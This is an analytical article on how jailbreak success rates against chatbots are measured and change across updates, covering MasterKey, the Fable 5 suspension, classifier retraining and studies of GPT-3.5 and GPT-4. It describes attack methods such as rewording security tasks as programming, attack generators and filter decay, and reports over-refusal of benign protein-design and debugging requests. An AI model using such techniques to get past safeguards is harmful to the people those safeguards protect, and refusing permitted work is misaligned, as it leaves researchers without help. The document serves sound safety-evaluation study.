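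Deng and colleagues describe the MasterKey results as, to their knowledge, the first successful jailbreaks of Bard and Bing Chat. But in their first experiment, existing prompts had already succeeded 27 times on Bard and 43 times on Bing Chat, so only the frequency of success was new.

A press release from NTU Singapore (2023) made a stronger claim, that MasterKey's prompts were three times more effective than prompts generated by language models. That is about right against the average of the three other models, but Vicuna lowers that average because it sometimes carried out an instruction inside a prompt instead of rewording it. MasterKey was 1.9 times as effective as GPT-4, the best of the three.

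Even that comparison favoured MasterKey. It had trained on the same 85 prompts that it rewrote in the test, and on the researchers' own prompt, which already worked on Bard and Bing Chat. Its rewards had also come from commercial chatbots. The other models had no such preparation, and the paper does not report that the researchers kept the test questions out of the training. The results show that the whole process, including the human effort, worked on these services. They are weaker evidence that MasterKey could do as well with unfamiliar prompts, questions or chatbots.

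The denominator problem also makes the size of the improvement uncertain. The 7.33% baseline is almost the same as the 7.32% from the first experiment, and that figure would be 2.93% under the stated design. The paper gives no success counts for MasterKey, so readers cannot check its 21.58% this way. MasterKey was about three times as effective as the existing prompts if both figures are too high by the same factor, and more than seven times as effective if only the baseline is too high.

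The second headline result, a "prompt success rate" of 26.05%, is harder to accept. The paper defines this rate as the share of generated prompts that succeeded at least once. The figure equals the average of four percentages in the results: 38.2% for GPT-3.5, 42.3% for GPT-4, 11.2% for Bard and 12.5% for Bing Chat. But the text describes the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 percentages as the share of successful jailbreaks that came from the most effective prompts, which is a different quantity.

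The four percentages cannot all fit the definition either. Every successful query comes from a prompt that has succeeded at least once, so if each prompt is tested on the same number of questions, as it was here, the success rate per query cannot exceed the success rate per prompt. On GPT-3.5, however, 43.7% of queries succeeded but supposedly only 38.2% of prompts did. The figures for Bard and Bing Chat are impossible for the same reason. The 26.05% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many of MasterKey's prompts worked.

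### Ernie and account suspension

The researchers left Ernie out of the first experiment because it worked best in Chinese and few Chinese jailbreak prompts existed. Baidu also suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts, which made a large test impractical.

Deng and colleagues later ran a small test on Ernie, translating 20 of the generated prompts and the 20 questions into simplified Chinese. The average success rate was 6.45%. They concluded that the jailbreaks could work in another language and on another model, and even a few successes would support that. The rate is not comparable with the 21.58%, because the sample was much smaller and, as the researchers had warned earlier in the paper, translation could spoil a jailbreak prompt. The low rate might reflect the translation as much as Ernie's safeguards.

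A success rate per query leaves out the protection that account suspension gives. An attacker who loses an account after a few failures has a harder task than one who can try 17,000 times, even if each attempt is equally likely to work. The service that suspends accounts is also tested least, so the study has the least evidence about its other safeguards. Large comparisons like this one are easiest to run on services that allow repeated attacks, so they can miss a protection that affects real attackers.

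Researchers still face this limit. Under its *Usage Policies*, OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or users, although users can contest a decision. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in effect in November 2025. The restrictions varied substantially, and some left it unclear whether legitimate work, including security research, was allowed.

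### What the rates can show now

The study gives good evidence that all four main targets had exploitable weaknesses in 2023, and that a trained generator could bypass their safeguards more often than known prompts did. Neither finding depends on the exact denominators used for the success rates. The study also showed that a chatbot could resist nearly all existing jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

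In the slides for their 2024 talk, Deng and colleagues proposed using their generator for safety benchmarking and for checking whether a model complies with regulations. Either use would require a record of exactly what they tested, but the paper gives neither the dates of the tests nor the versions of the chatbots. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the services changed between the first experiment and the second, and cannot match the rates to a particular release.

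Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test because the researchers withheld their most effective prompts and training data for safety reasons. Chu and colleagues could not get MasterKey's source code for their comparison of attacks, so they used the best template in the MasterKey paper to rewrite one well-known prompt. Their result therefore doesn't measure what the generator could produce against a new target.

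The 2023 rates don't show how often an attack would succeed on today's ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The providers have replaced the models, and they had a chance to block the successful attacks because Deng and colleagues reported them. NTU Singapore claimed that MasterKey could keep producing new jailbreaks even after developers patched their chatbots, but the paper contains no test before and after a patch. Deng and colleagues did note that many of the 85 existing prompts had already stopped working on newer versions of the services.

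## How safeguards change after release

Providers keep changing a chatbot's safeguards after release, sometimes in response to a particular jailbreak. Outsiders often cannot tell when a change has happened, so they may not know which version of the service a success rate applies to.

### Six kinds of change

A provider that learns of a jailbreak has at least six ways to respond.

| Change | Speed | What an outsider can see |
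|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Usually the slowest | A new version name, unless the provider keeps the old one |
| Retrain, add or tighten a filter | From under a day to a few weeks | Different refusals, unless the provider announces the change |
| Alter the hidden instructions | As fast as editing text | Different behaviour, unless the provider publishes the instructions |
| Send risky requests to another model | Fast, if the other model is already running | A notice, if the provider chooses to show one |
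| Restrict an account | Immediate | Nothing, except to the account holder |
| Withdraw the service | The same day | Everything |

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that retraining is slow partly because a model's refusal behaviour is built into its parameters, which makes it expensive to update. A new model does not always get a new name. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Two tests of "deepseek-chat" in that period may therefore have measured different models.

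A provider can replace a filter without touching the main model. It can also make an existing filter stricter without training, by lowering its threshold for blocking requests. Anthropic describes the safety margin around Fable 5 as adjustable in this way. From outside, a stricter filter and a retrained model can look the same, because both produce a refusal where there used to be an answer.

Changing the system prompt takes only a text edit. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from Claude's published system prompt about the suspension of Fable 5, which occurred after the model's training data ended. The passage supplies facts, but a provider could add a rule about prohibited requests just as easily. Abraham and Bucknall did not try to measure system prompt changes across providers, because outsiders generally cannot inspect the prompts in use.

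When Fable 5 launched, some of its safeguards were hidden from users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) on June 11, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. Hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let the company release them quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would start telling users whenever a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology.

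Developers can also loosen a safeguard for approved accounts only. Anthropic expects to block activities such as penetration testing on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". If it introduces such controls, a request that fails from an ordinary account could succeed from an approved one.

A model that its developer has withdrawn may still be available through other services. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10.

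### Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a larger safety margin than any earlier model. Within days, US officials heard that researchers had jailbroken it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, attributes the finding to Amazon and several other companies, while Anthropic mentions only Amazon's researchers. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the researchers reworded a security exercise as ordinary programming work. Neither Techzine nor Anthropic mentions an attack generator, so the researchers apparently found the technique by hand.

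On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CNAS reports that the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix a jailbreak and disable access. It also reports that the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release.

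Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the finding with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining replies are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It does not give the number of attempts, the range of wordings or the old classifier's result on the same prompts. The figure covers only one known technique. Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, reports it accurately but puts it under a subheading that makes a much broader claim about "nearly all known exploits". An attacker who noticed the new blocks would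 try something else, and the 99% figure does not measure how long that would take.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing unit, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic gives no test results. On July 29 the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that it had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The announcement does not compare this result with results for the June safeguards, so it cannot show whether the new classifier was the reason.

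Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that reproduced the Amazon results in Anthropic's tests. A user whose request Fable 5 blocks could therefore still get much the same answer from Opus 4.8. A tester who counted blocks would record a failed attack, even though it might count as a success if judged by the final answer.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags legitimate requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not publish a figure for the increase. Anthropic's guidelines class debugging as a benign use that the classifiers are not intended to block. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the model too restrictive when it first came out.

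### Deciding how urgent a fix is

Anthropic argued that the industry and governments had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks needed urgent action. Its draft severity scale, published in July, scores a cyber jailbreak on capability gain, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers may raise this level, for example when the provider has no quick fix, but may not lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

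The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since published version 1.0 of a similar framework. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari's *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework uses four similar scores, each from 0 to 3, and gives capability gain the most weight. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

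A jailbreak's rating on either scale can fall because other tools have improved, as with Log4Shell, so a falling rating is not evidence that the safeguard has improved.

### How a filter learns from new attacks

A filter learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless, but a provider that has just discovered a jailbreak may have only a few examples of it. *Rapid Response* (2024) studied jailbreak proliferation, in which a program writes many variants of the observed attacks as training data for a filter. The trained filter substantially reduced the success of both the kinds of jailbreak it had trained on and unfamiliar kinds, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests.

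Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that language models write from a set of rules. The rules, which the company calls a constitution, describe permitted and prohibited content. To cover a new threat, the provider can change the rules and generate new training data. In the version that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, one filter checks the model's output as it appears, and another checks the input for attempts to get around the output filter. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected version of Claude and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals rose by less than one percentage point, and computing costs rose by nearly 24%.

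The next version changed the design of the filters as well as their training. Perez and Sharma (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the earlier output filter judged replies in isolation, which attackers could exploit. The new filters read each reply together with the conversation that led to it. To save computing, filters that need little of it check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to filters that need more. The system also uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity. It used one-fortieth as much computing as a basic version of the new filter and refused 0.05% of production traffic. In over 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That result covers only a strict kind of universal jailbreak, so it is compatible with an attack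 that worked on seven of the eight questions.

Ming and colleagues describe a faster cycle at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a filter for other companies' chatbots. Staff first confirm that the filter has missed something, either a new way of disguising requests or a new category of harm, and supply at least 30 examples. To help them find new categories, a program measures how far each conversation x lies from the filter's training data:

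s(x) = average of 1 − cos(x, x′) over the ten nearest training examples x′.

The program groups unusual conversations and sends the larger groups to staff, who decide whether they show a real gap.

Once staff confirm a gap, language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. If the gap involves a new disguise, the harmless half includes innocent requests in that disguise, so that the filter does not learn to treat the disguise as proof of harm. The current filter then classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example the filter got wrong or was unsure about, along with some easy ones, and trains a new filter on these and the examples from earlier rounds.

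The decision to release the new filter depends on its F1 score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of harmful inputs the filter blocks, FP the number of harmless inputs it blocks, and FN the number of harmful inputs it misses. The score must be at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, and no score on an earlier threat may fall by more than 5 points. A filter that narrowly misses these targets gets extra training. If a second attempt fails, staff take over.

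The paper follows six rounds between April and June 2026:

| Round | New threat | F1 before the round | F1 after the round | F1 after round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests in archaic language | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| 2 | Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| 3 | Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
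| 5 | Role-play | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| 6 | Requests in mathematical notation | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

The filter kept almost all its gains in later rounds. It also scored between 92 and 97 on reproductions of three published attacks that were not in its training data. But training on one threat did little to improve its performance on the next. After five rounds, the score on mathematical notation had risen only from 57.95 to 68.67, and it reached 97 only when the system trained on that threat directly. Ming and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts and did not run an attack generator against each new filter, so the scores do not measure how well the filter would resist new attacks generated against it.

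Retraining doesn't always increase over-refusal. The original filter caught 97.38% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.87% of harmless ones. After round 5, it caught 97.70% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.71% of the harmless ones. A test that measured only attack success would have missed the original filter's false alarms.

Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. That doesn't include the time before anyone noticed the threat. AdaptiveGuard, a rival system that retrains only when it detects unusual-looking input, never adapted to either kind of misinformation because the requests looked ordinary.

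Sangfor's system closed 14 of 15 gaps in two months. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff then took over. If Sangfor released each fix separately, its filter changed every four or five days, so a two-week jailbreak test could have covered three or four versions of it.

### The cost in refused requests

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three successive Claude models refused research requests about protein design. The 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and the prompts in each set share a task but differ in the target protein. The benign version uses a human protein with no security concerns, the borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The researchers sent every prompt to each model five times,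 and three models from other companies judged the replies.

| Type of prompt | Opus 4.5 refused | Opus 4.6 refused | Opus 4.7 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going by the majority of the five replies, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Twenty-one of those 23 prompts were benign and two were borderline.

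Weidener and colleagues summarise the change with Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1, while one that refuses everything scores 0. The score was 0.671 for Opus 4.5, 0.667 for Opus 4.6 and 0.234 for Opus 4.7.

The researchers conclude that the stricter behaviour did not improve detection of harmful requests. Their test could not have shown an improvement, because the earlier models already refused every dual-use prompt. The prompts were also undisguised. Opus 4.7's safeguards might stop more jailbreaks than those of Opus 4.6, but RefusalBench did not include any. It provides good evidence that the stricter behaviour hinders biologists, but almost none about its benefit.

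It is also unclear which safeguard changed. The judges gave "safety policy" as the reason for 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models, and Weidener and colleagues take this uniformity as a sign of a filter with a few standard replies. The increase may therefore have come from the filter around Opus 4.7, not from the model. All the tests took place in May 2026, so the results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reflect the safeguards those models had that month, which may differ from the ones they launched with.

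The 76.6% is consistent with the 0.05% that Perez and Sharma report for their own system. Few users design proteins, so a filter could block most of that work and barely affect the average for all traffic. Providers that report only that average can miss serious disruption to one profession.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a service behaves and that the provider does not disclose. To find out how much providers reveal, they scored nine companies on up to 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary API access. The average score was 44.4% of the available points. OpenAI got the most points and Meta the fewest.

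| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Gives API models dated or numbered names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents snapshots that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| Marks safety-related changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot behind its safety results | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the API serves the system it evaluated | 0 of 9 |
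| States which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

The last row covers only the seven companies with both an API and a consumer chatbot. Release notes recorded new models and prices more reliably than changes in existing models' behaviour. The paper gives the number of providers that document such changes by version as three in one place and four in another.

Testers cannot tell from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card which snapshot produced its safety results. The card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic was the only provider that named the snapshot it had tested, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest results from several internal versions.

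The date on a model snapshot identifies the model but not the filters or instructions around it, so those safeguards can still change between jailbreak tests. Outsiders also have to trust the provider that the model itself is the same. Replicate, a company that hosts models, offers a stronger guarantee by labeling each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing in that version has changed.

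The scores measure disclosure, so they cannot show how often providers make silent updates. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence without rescoring them. Independent tests could fill some of the gaps, but six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to system prompts, filters and routing within a fixed period. Larger changes in behaviour would require updated documentation or a new safety evaluation. A log would let a tester separate results from before and after a change like the one Anthropic made to Fable 5, without revealing how a filter works.

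## Whether old attacks still work on updated chatbots

After learning of a jailbreak, a provider can block the known prompt or remove the weakness it exploited. The old prompt fails either way, but testing a new prompt aimed at the same weakness might reveal which fix the provider made.

Researchers can test an updated chatbot in two ways. They can replay a fixed set of jailbreak prompts against every version, which shows how well the chatbot resists people who copy old prompts. They can also run the attack generator again on each version, which shows how well the chatbot resists people willing to do the same.

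### How the two tests can disagree

In an invented example, a tester chooses 100 prohibited requests, pairs each with a jailbreak from a public forum and sends the prompts to a chatbot. The tester also runs an attack generator on the same requests, with up to 20 attempts at each. The provider then updates the chatbot, and the tester repeats both tests.

| Test | Requests fulfilled before | Requests fulfilled after | Relative fall |
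|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | 40% | 5% | 88% |
| Regenerated attack | 45% | 42% | 7% |

The update stopped most people who copy prompts, which is useful because copying takes no skill. But someone with the generator can still do almost as much harm as before, so a provider that published only the first row would overstate how much danger the update removed.

The 3-point fall in the second row could also be chance. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it would vary if the tester repeated everything) is

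√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.42 × 0.58/100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 11. The tester would need roughly 2,100 requests before a 3-point fall stood clear of chance.

An update can also make attacks take more attempts without changing the success rate much. Suppose the generator typically needed 4 attempts per success before the update and 15 afterwards. Even if the success rate barely changed, the provider would have many more chances to notice the attacker and close the account. A tester who regenerates an attack should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

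### GPT-3.5 in 2023

Two studies from 2023 and early 2024 tested the same three snapshots of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in March, June and November 2023. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared online and grouped similar prompts into families. The main test combined 55 prompts from the eleven major families with 390 prohibited questions. The researchers also tried 129 prompts from smaller families.

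In *All in How You Ask for It*, Kazuhiro Takemoto paired each of the same 390 questions with 24 human-written prompts from the same collection. He compared these prompts with a generator that has the target model reword the question. He ran the generator again on each snapshot, with up to 25 candidates per question.

| What the researchers measured | March | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen: questions without a jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
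| Shen: 55 major prompts, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Shen: best of the 55 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Shen: 129 other prompts, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Takemoto: at least one of 24 old prompts worked | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |
| Takemoto: regenerated attack | over 80% | over 80% | 81.0% |

By November, the 55 prompts did much worse than no jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered the plain questions as often as it had in March, so OpenAI had not made the model more cautious about those subjects in general. Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, including a simple sum, inside prompts that had stopped working, and the November version still refused. It was evidently reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the question, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

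When software slightly reworded the old prompts, the success rate of the best one rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The average across the prompts reached only 38.8%, compared with 68.5% in March. The safeguard therefore did more than block exact copies, but at least part of the weakness remained.

The success rate of Takemoto's old prompts also fell by a third between March and November, while that of the regenerated attack held steady. The gap was widest for requests that GPT-3.5 normally refused. In November, it never answered the plain questions about illegal activity in 25 tries each. At least one old prompt worked for 10% of those questions, and the regenerated attack worked for 60%. For fraud, the figures were 0%, 6.7% and 66.7%. The overall figure of 81.0% is less informative because it includes subjects such as political lobbying, where GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the plain questions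 without any attack.

The two studies seem to disagree about how far the old prompts had faded by November, with one reporting 10.3% and the other 51.3%. But Shen and colleagues averaged over single attempts, while Takemoto counted a question as a success if any of 24 prompts worked. If 24 attempts each had an independent 10.3% chance, at least one would work for

1 − (1 − 0.103)²⁴ ≈ 93%

of questions. The actual figure was far lower, probably because the successes clustered on the easier questions. Counting any success among many attempts makes a blocked prompt set look healthier than it is, since a few survivors can keep the rate up.

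Takemoto concluded that updates did not affect his method, but three versions of one model are limited evidence for that. The target also writes its own attacks, so updating it changes the attacker too. When Gemini Pro reworded the questions for GPT-3.5, instead of GPT-3.5 itself, success dropped from 81.0% to 65.1%. An updated model could therefore be harder to attack but better at rewording, which would keep the success rate steady. Using the same separate attacker model for every version would rule this out.

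### Repeated tests in 2024

The 2023 comparison used snapshots that customers had to select by date. Many customers use a general model name and get whichever version the provider assigns to it. Chu and colleagues tested two such names every two weeks. On February 16, 2024, OpenAI switched the GPT-3.5 name from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024. After that, human-written jailbreaks and most attacks that disguise a request through encoding or translation largely stopped working, while GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP remained relatively stable. The GPT-4 name stayed on its June 2023 snapshot, and only two attacks weakened against it, both slightly.

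One would expect this pattern if regenerated attacks survive an update and unchanged ones do not. But Chu and colleagues published these results as a graph without exact figures, and they do not say whether they reran the generators every two weeks or reused earlier output.

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023), which they later extended to newer models, gives each version's exact refusal rates against the same three generators. GPT-4 judged the refusals, and a higher rate means a safer result.

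| Version | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 14.4% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 56.2% | 36.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 25.0% | 23.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 20.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 33.8% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 53.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 13.7% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 21.9% | 10.6% | 21.3% |
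| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 45.6% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 55.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |

Later versions were not always more resistant to attack. GPT-3.5 improved in November 2023 and lost most of the gain in January. GPT-4 improved twice, then fell back in April. GPT-4o improved with each version. The larger changes are well beyond the variation between the three runs of each test, which was under 5 points.

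Updates changed GPTFuzzer's results the most. GPT-3.5's refusal rate for GPTFuzzer prompts rose by almost 42 points in November 2023, compared with 10 or 11 for PAIR and TAP. GPT-4's refusal rate for them fell by 40 points in April 2024, compared with 5 to 7 for the other two. Of the three, only GPTFuzzer starts from human-written jailbreaks, so adding, weakening or removing a safeguard that recognises well-known prompts would affect it most. The figures fit this explanation, although OpenAI has not confirmed it. They also suggest that an update's effect on an attack depends more on whether the generator relies on old prompts than on whether a program or a person wrote the final text.

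GPT-3.5's November gains against PAIR and TAP qualify Takemoto's conclusion, because they suggest that an update can also weaken attacks that don't rely on known prompts. However, like Chu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether they regenerated the attacks for each version. In their overview, they describe making attacks with a substitute model and then testing them on each version, but when they describe the jailbreaks, the attacker learns from the target's replies. If they reused the same attacks, the table shows how a fixed set became less effective across versions.

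They also ran weekly tests from late January 2024, which detected GPT-3.5's version change that February. That week, accuracy fell on three classification tasks and rose on another. The tests did not include jailbreaks, but they show that an outsider can detect a version change by regularly sending the same questions.

Open models are useful for comparison because researchers can keep and test their own copies, so a provider's hidden filters cannot affect the results. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in these models either. Later versions of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models resisted attacks better, but among the models with 32 billion parameters, the newest, Qwen3, resisted them less well than earlier ones.

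In a controlled experiment, the researchers further trained a small Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. Its refusal rate rose from 16.9% to 86.3% under PAIR, from 15.6% to 90.6% under TAP and from 13.7% to 43.8% under GPTFuzzer. Safety training can therefore protect against more than known prompts. However, the training also lowered the model's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative from 83.8% to 52.2%. The November GPT-3.5 snapshot also resisted jailbreaks strongly but did poorly on classification, partly because it often ignored the required answer format.

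These four studies are not fully independent. Takemoto took his questions and old prompts from Shen and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues used questions that Chu and colleagues assembled. The papers by Shen, Chu and Liu also share several authors. Any flaw in those questions or prompts could affect more than one result.

The newest commercial model in the four studies is the GPT-4o snapshot from November 2024, so those studies cannot show how well regenerated attacks work after updates to the chatbots of 2026. None of the 2026 tests of Sangfor's filter, Claude's refusals and Fable 5's new classifier reports a success rate for attacks regenerated after the update. A direct test would run the same generator, with the same attacker model, judge and query budget, against a current chatbot before and after an update.

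### What happens to a filter that stays the same

A safeguard can also become weaker without changing, because attackers move on to new prompts. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained an input filter to detect jailbreaks using one month of data from 2023, then tested it on the following nine months. The filter missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end.

The data contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests. Providers do not share their traffic, so the researchers approximated it. They drew some jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where users voted on prompts, choosing popular ones more often. Others came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, with corrected labels. The ordinary requests came from real chatbot conversations. The measured rate of decay therefore depends partly on how well votes on a website reflect what attackers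 use.

Weekly retraining prevented most of the decline in the detector's accuracy, cutting the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% when the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests. The detector labelled the new prompts itself, so nobody had to label any after the first month. This worked because the human-written jailbreaks in the data changed gradually, and each week's new prompts resembled ones the detector already recognised.

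Self-labelling works poorly when an attack is completely new, because the detector is likely to label the attack harmless and then train on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that separates the suspected jailbreak from the question, combines it with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. With 1% of ordinary requests wrongly flagged, this system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. But it caught some machine-generated attacks that the retrained detector missed, including strings from GCG, because it tests what a prompt does to a model and does not need to have seen similar text before.

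The main dataset left out machine-generated attacks, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% therefore reflects ordinary changes in what people share online. An attack generator that revised its prompts each time one was blocked might find prompts the detector misses in much less than nine months.

### Measuring how much a chatbot has changed

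Testers sometimes want one number for how much an update has changed a chatbot's behaviour. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper without experiments, propose a drift statistic. It is the probability that two consecutive versions treat the same request differently:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)].

Here x is a request drawn from a chosen set, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are its outcomes under the old and new versions. An outcome is a broad category, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. In practice, the tester sends the same requests to both versions and calculates the share whose outcomes differ.

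The statistic does not reveal which version is safer. In the invented example, the fixed prompt set got 40 answers out of 100 before the update and 5 after it. Let b be the number of prompts that went from an answer to a refusal, and c the number that went the other way. For 100 prompts,

D = (b + c)/100, and the change in the success rate = (c − b)/100.

D adds together changes in both directions, so it can be the same whether the success rate rises or falls. If b is 37 and c is 2, D is 39% and the success rate falls by 35 points. If b is 2 and c is 37, D is still 39%, but the success rate rises by 35 points, from 40% to 75%.

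A small change in the success rate can also occur with either little drift or a lot. The regenerated attack in the example succeeded on 45 requests before the update and 42 after it, so b is 3 more than c. D could be as low as 3%, if the attack stopped working on three requests and nothing else changed. It could also be as high as 87%, if all 45 earlier successes failed and 42 other requests succeeded for the first time. Publishing b and c separately would distinguish these cases.

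The choice of requests also matters. If an update makes a chatbot refuse 39% of the harmless chemistry questions it used to answer, D on those questions is 39%, the same as for the blocked jailbreaks. The tester needs to know which requests the chatbot should refuse before deciding whether the change was an improvement.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a change may be an improvement, and they intend the statistic only to flag requests for someone to inspect. They also warn that it misses changes within an outcome category. For example, if the old version answered a request for ransomware with code that did not run and the new version supplies working code, both count as answers and D stays at zero.

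Random variation adds to the drift too. If a chatbot refuses a prompt with probability p each time, two attempts on the same unchanged version will disagree with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is 50% when p is one half. A tester should therefore compare the old version with itself first. Only drift beyond that level is evidence of an update.

### Why a success rate might fall

A fall on a fixed prompt set has at least five possible causes, and more than one can apply at once.

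| Possible cause | A check that would help |
|---|---|
| The provider blocked known prompts | Put harmless questions inside the old prompts, and regenerate the attack |
| The provider switched to a new model | Test the old snapshot and the new one in the same week |
| Random variation | Test one version several times in quick succession |
| The tester changed the judge | Score stored replies from both versions with the same judge |
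| The prompts became training data | Compare published prompts with equally old ones that nobody published |

The evidence for a block on known prompts is strongest for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which refused to do even a simple sum when the request was placed inside an old jailbreak. The safeguard was probably part of that version rather than a filter on OpenAI's whole API, because the old prompts still worked on the March snapshot. Takemoto probably tested all three snapshots after the November release, since he used the November model to judge their replies. The comparison was possible only because OpenAI had kept the earlier snapshots available, and nobody outside the company can repeat it once a provider retires a version.

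Random variation could explain the slight fluctuations that Chu and colleagues saw between fortnights in the attacks on GPT-3.5 after the February 2024 switch. They suspected further unannounced changes, but in their main comparison, results varied even without an update. PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 was 62%, give or take 5 points, and one attack on GPT-4 varied by 11 points.

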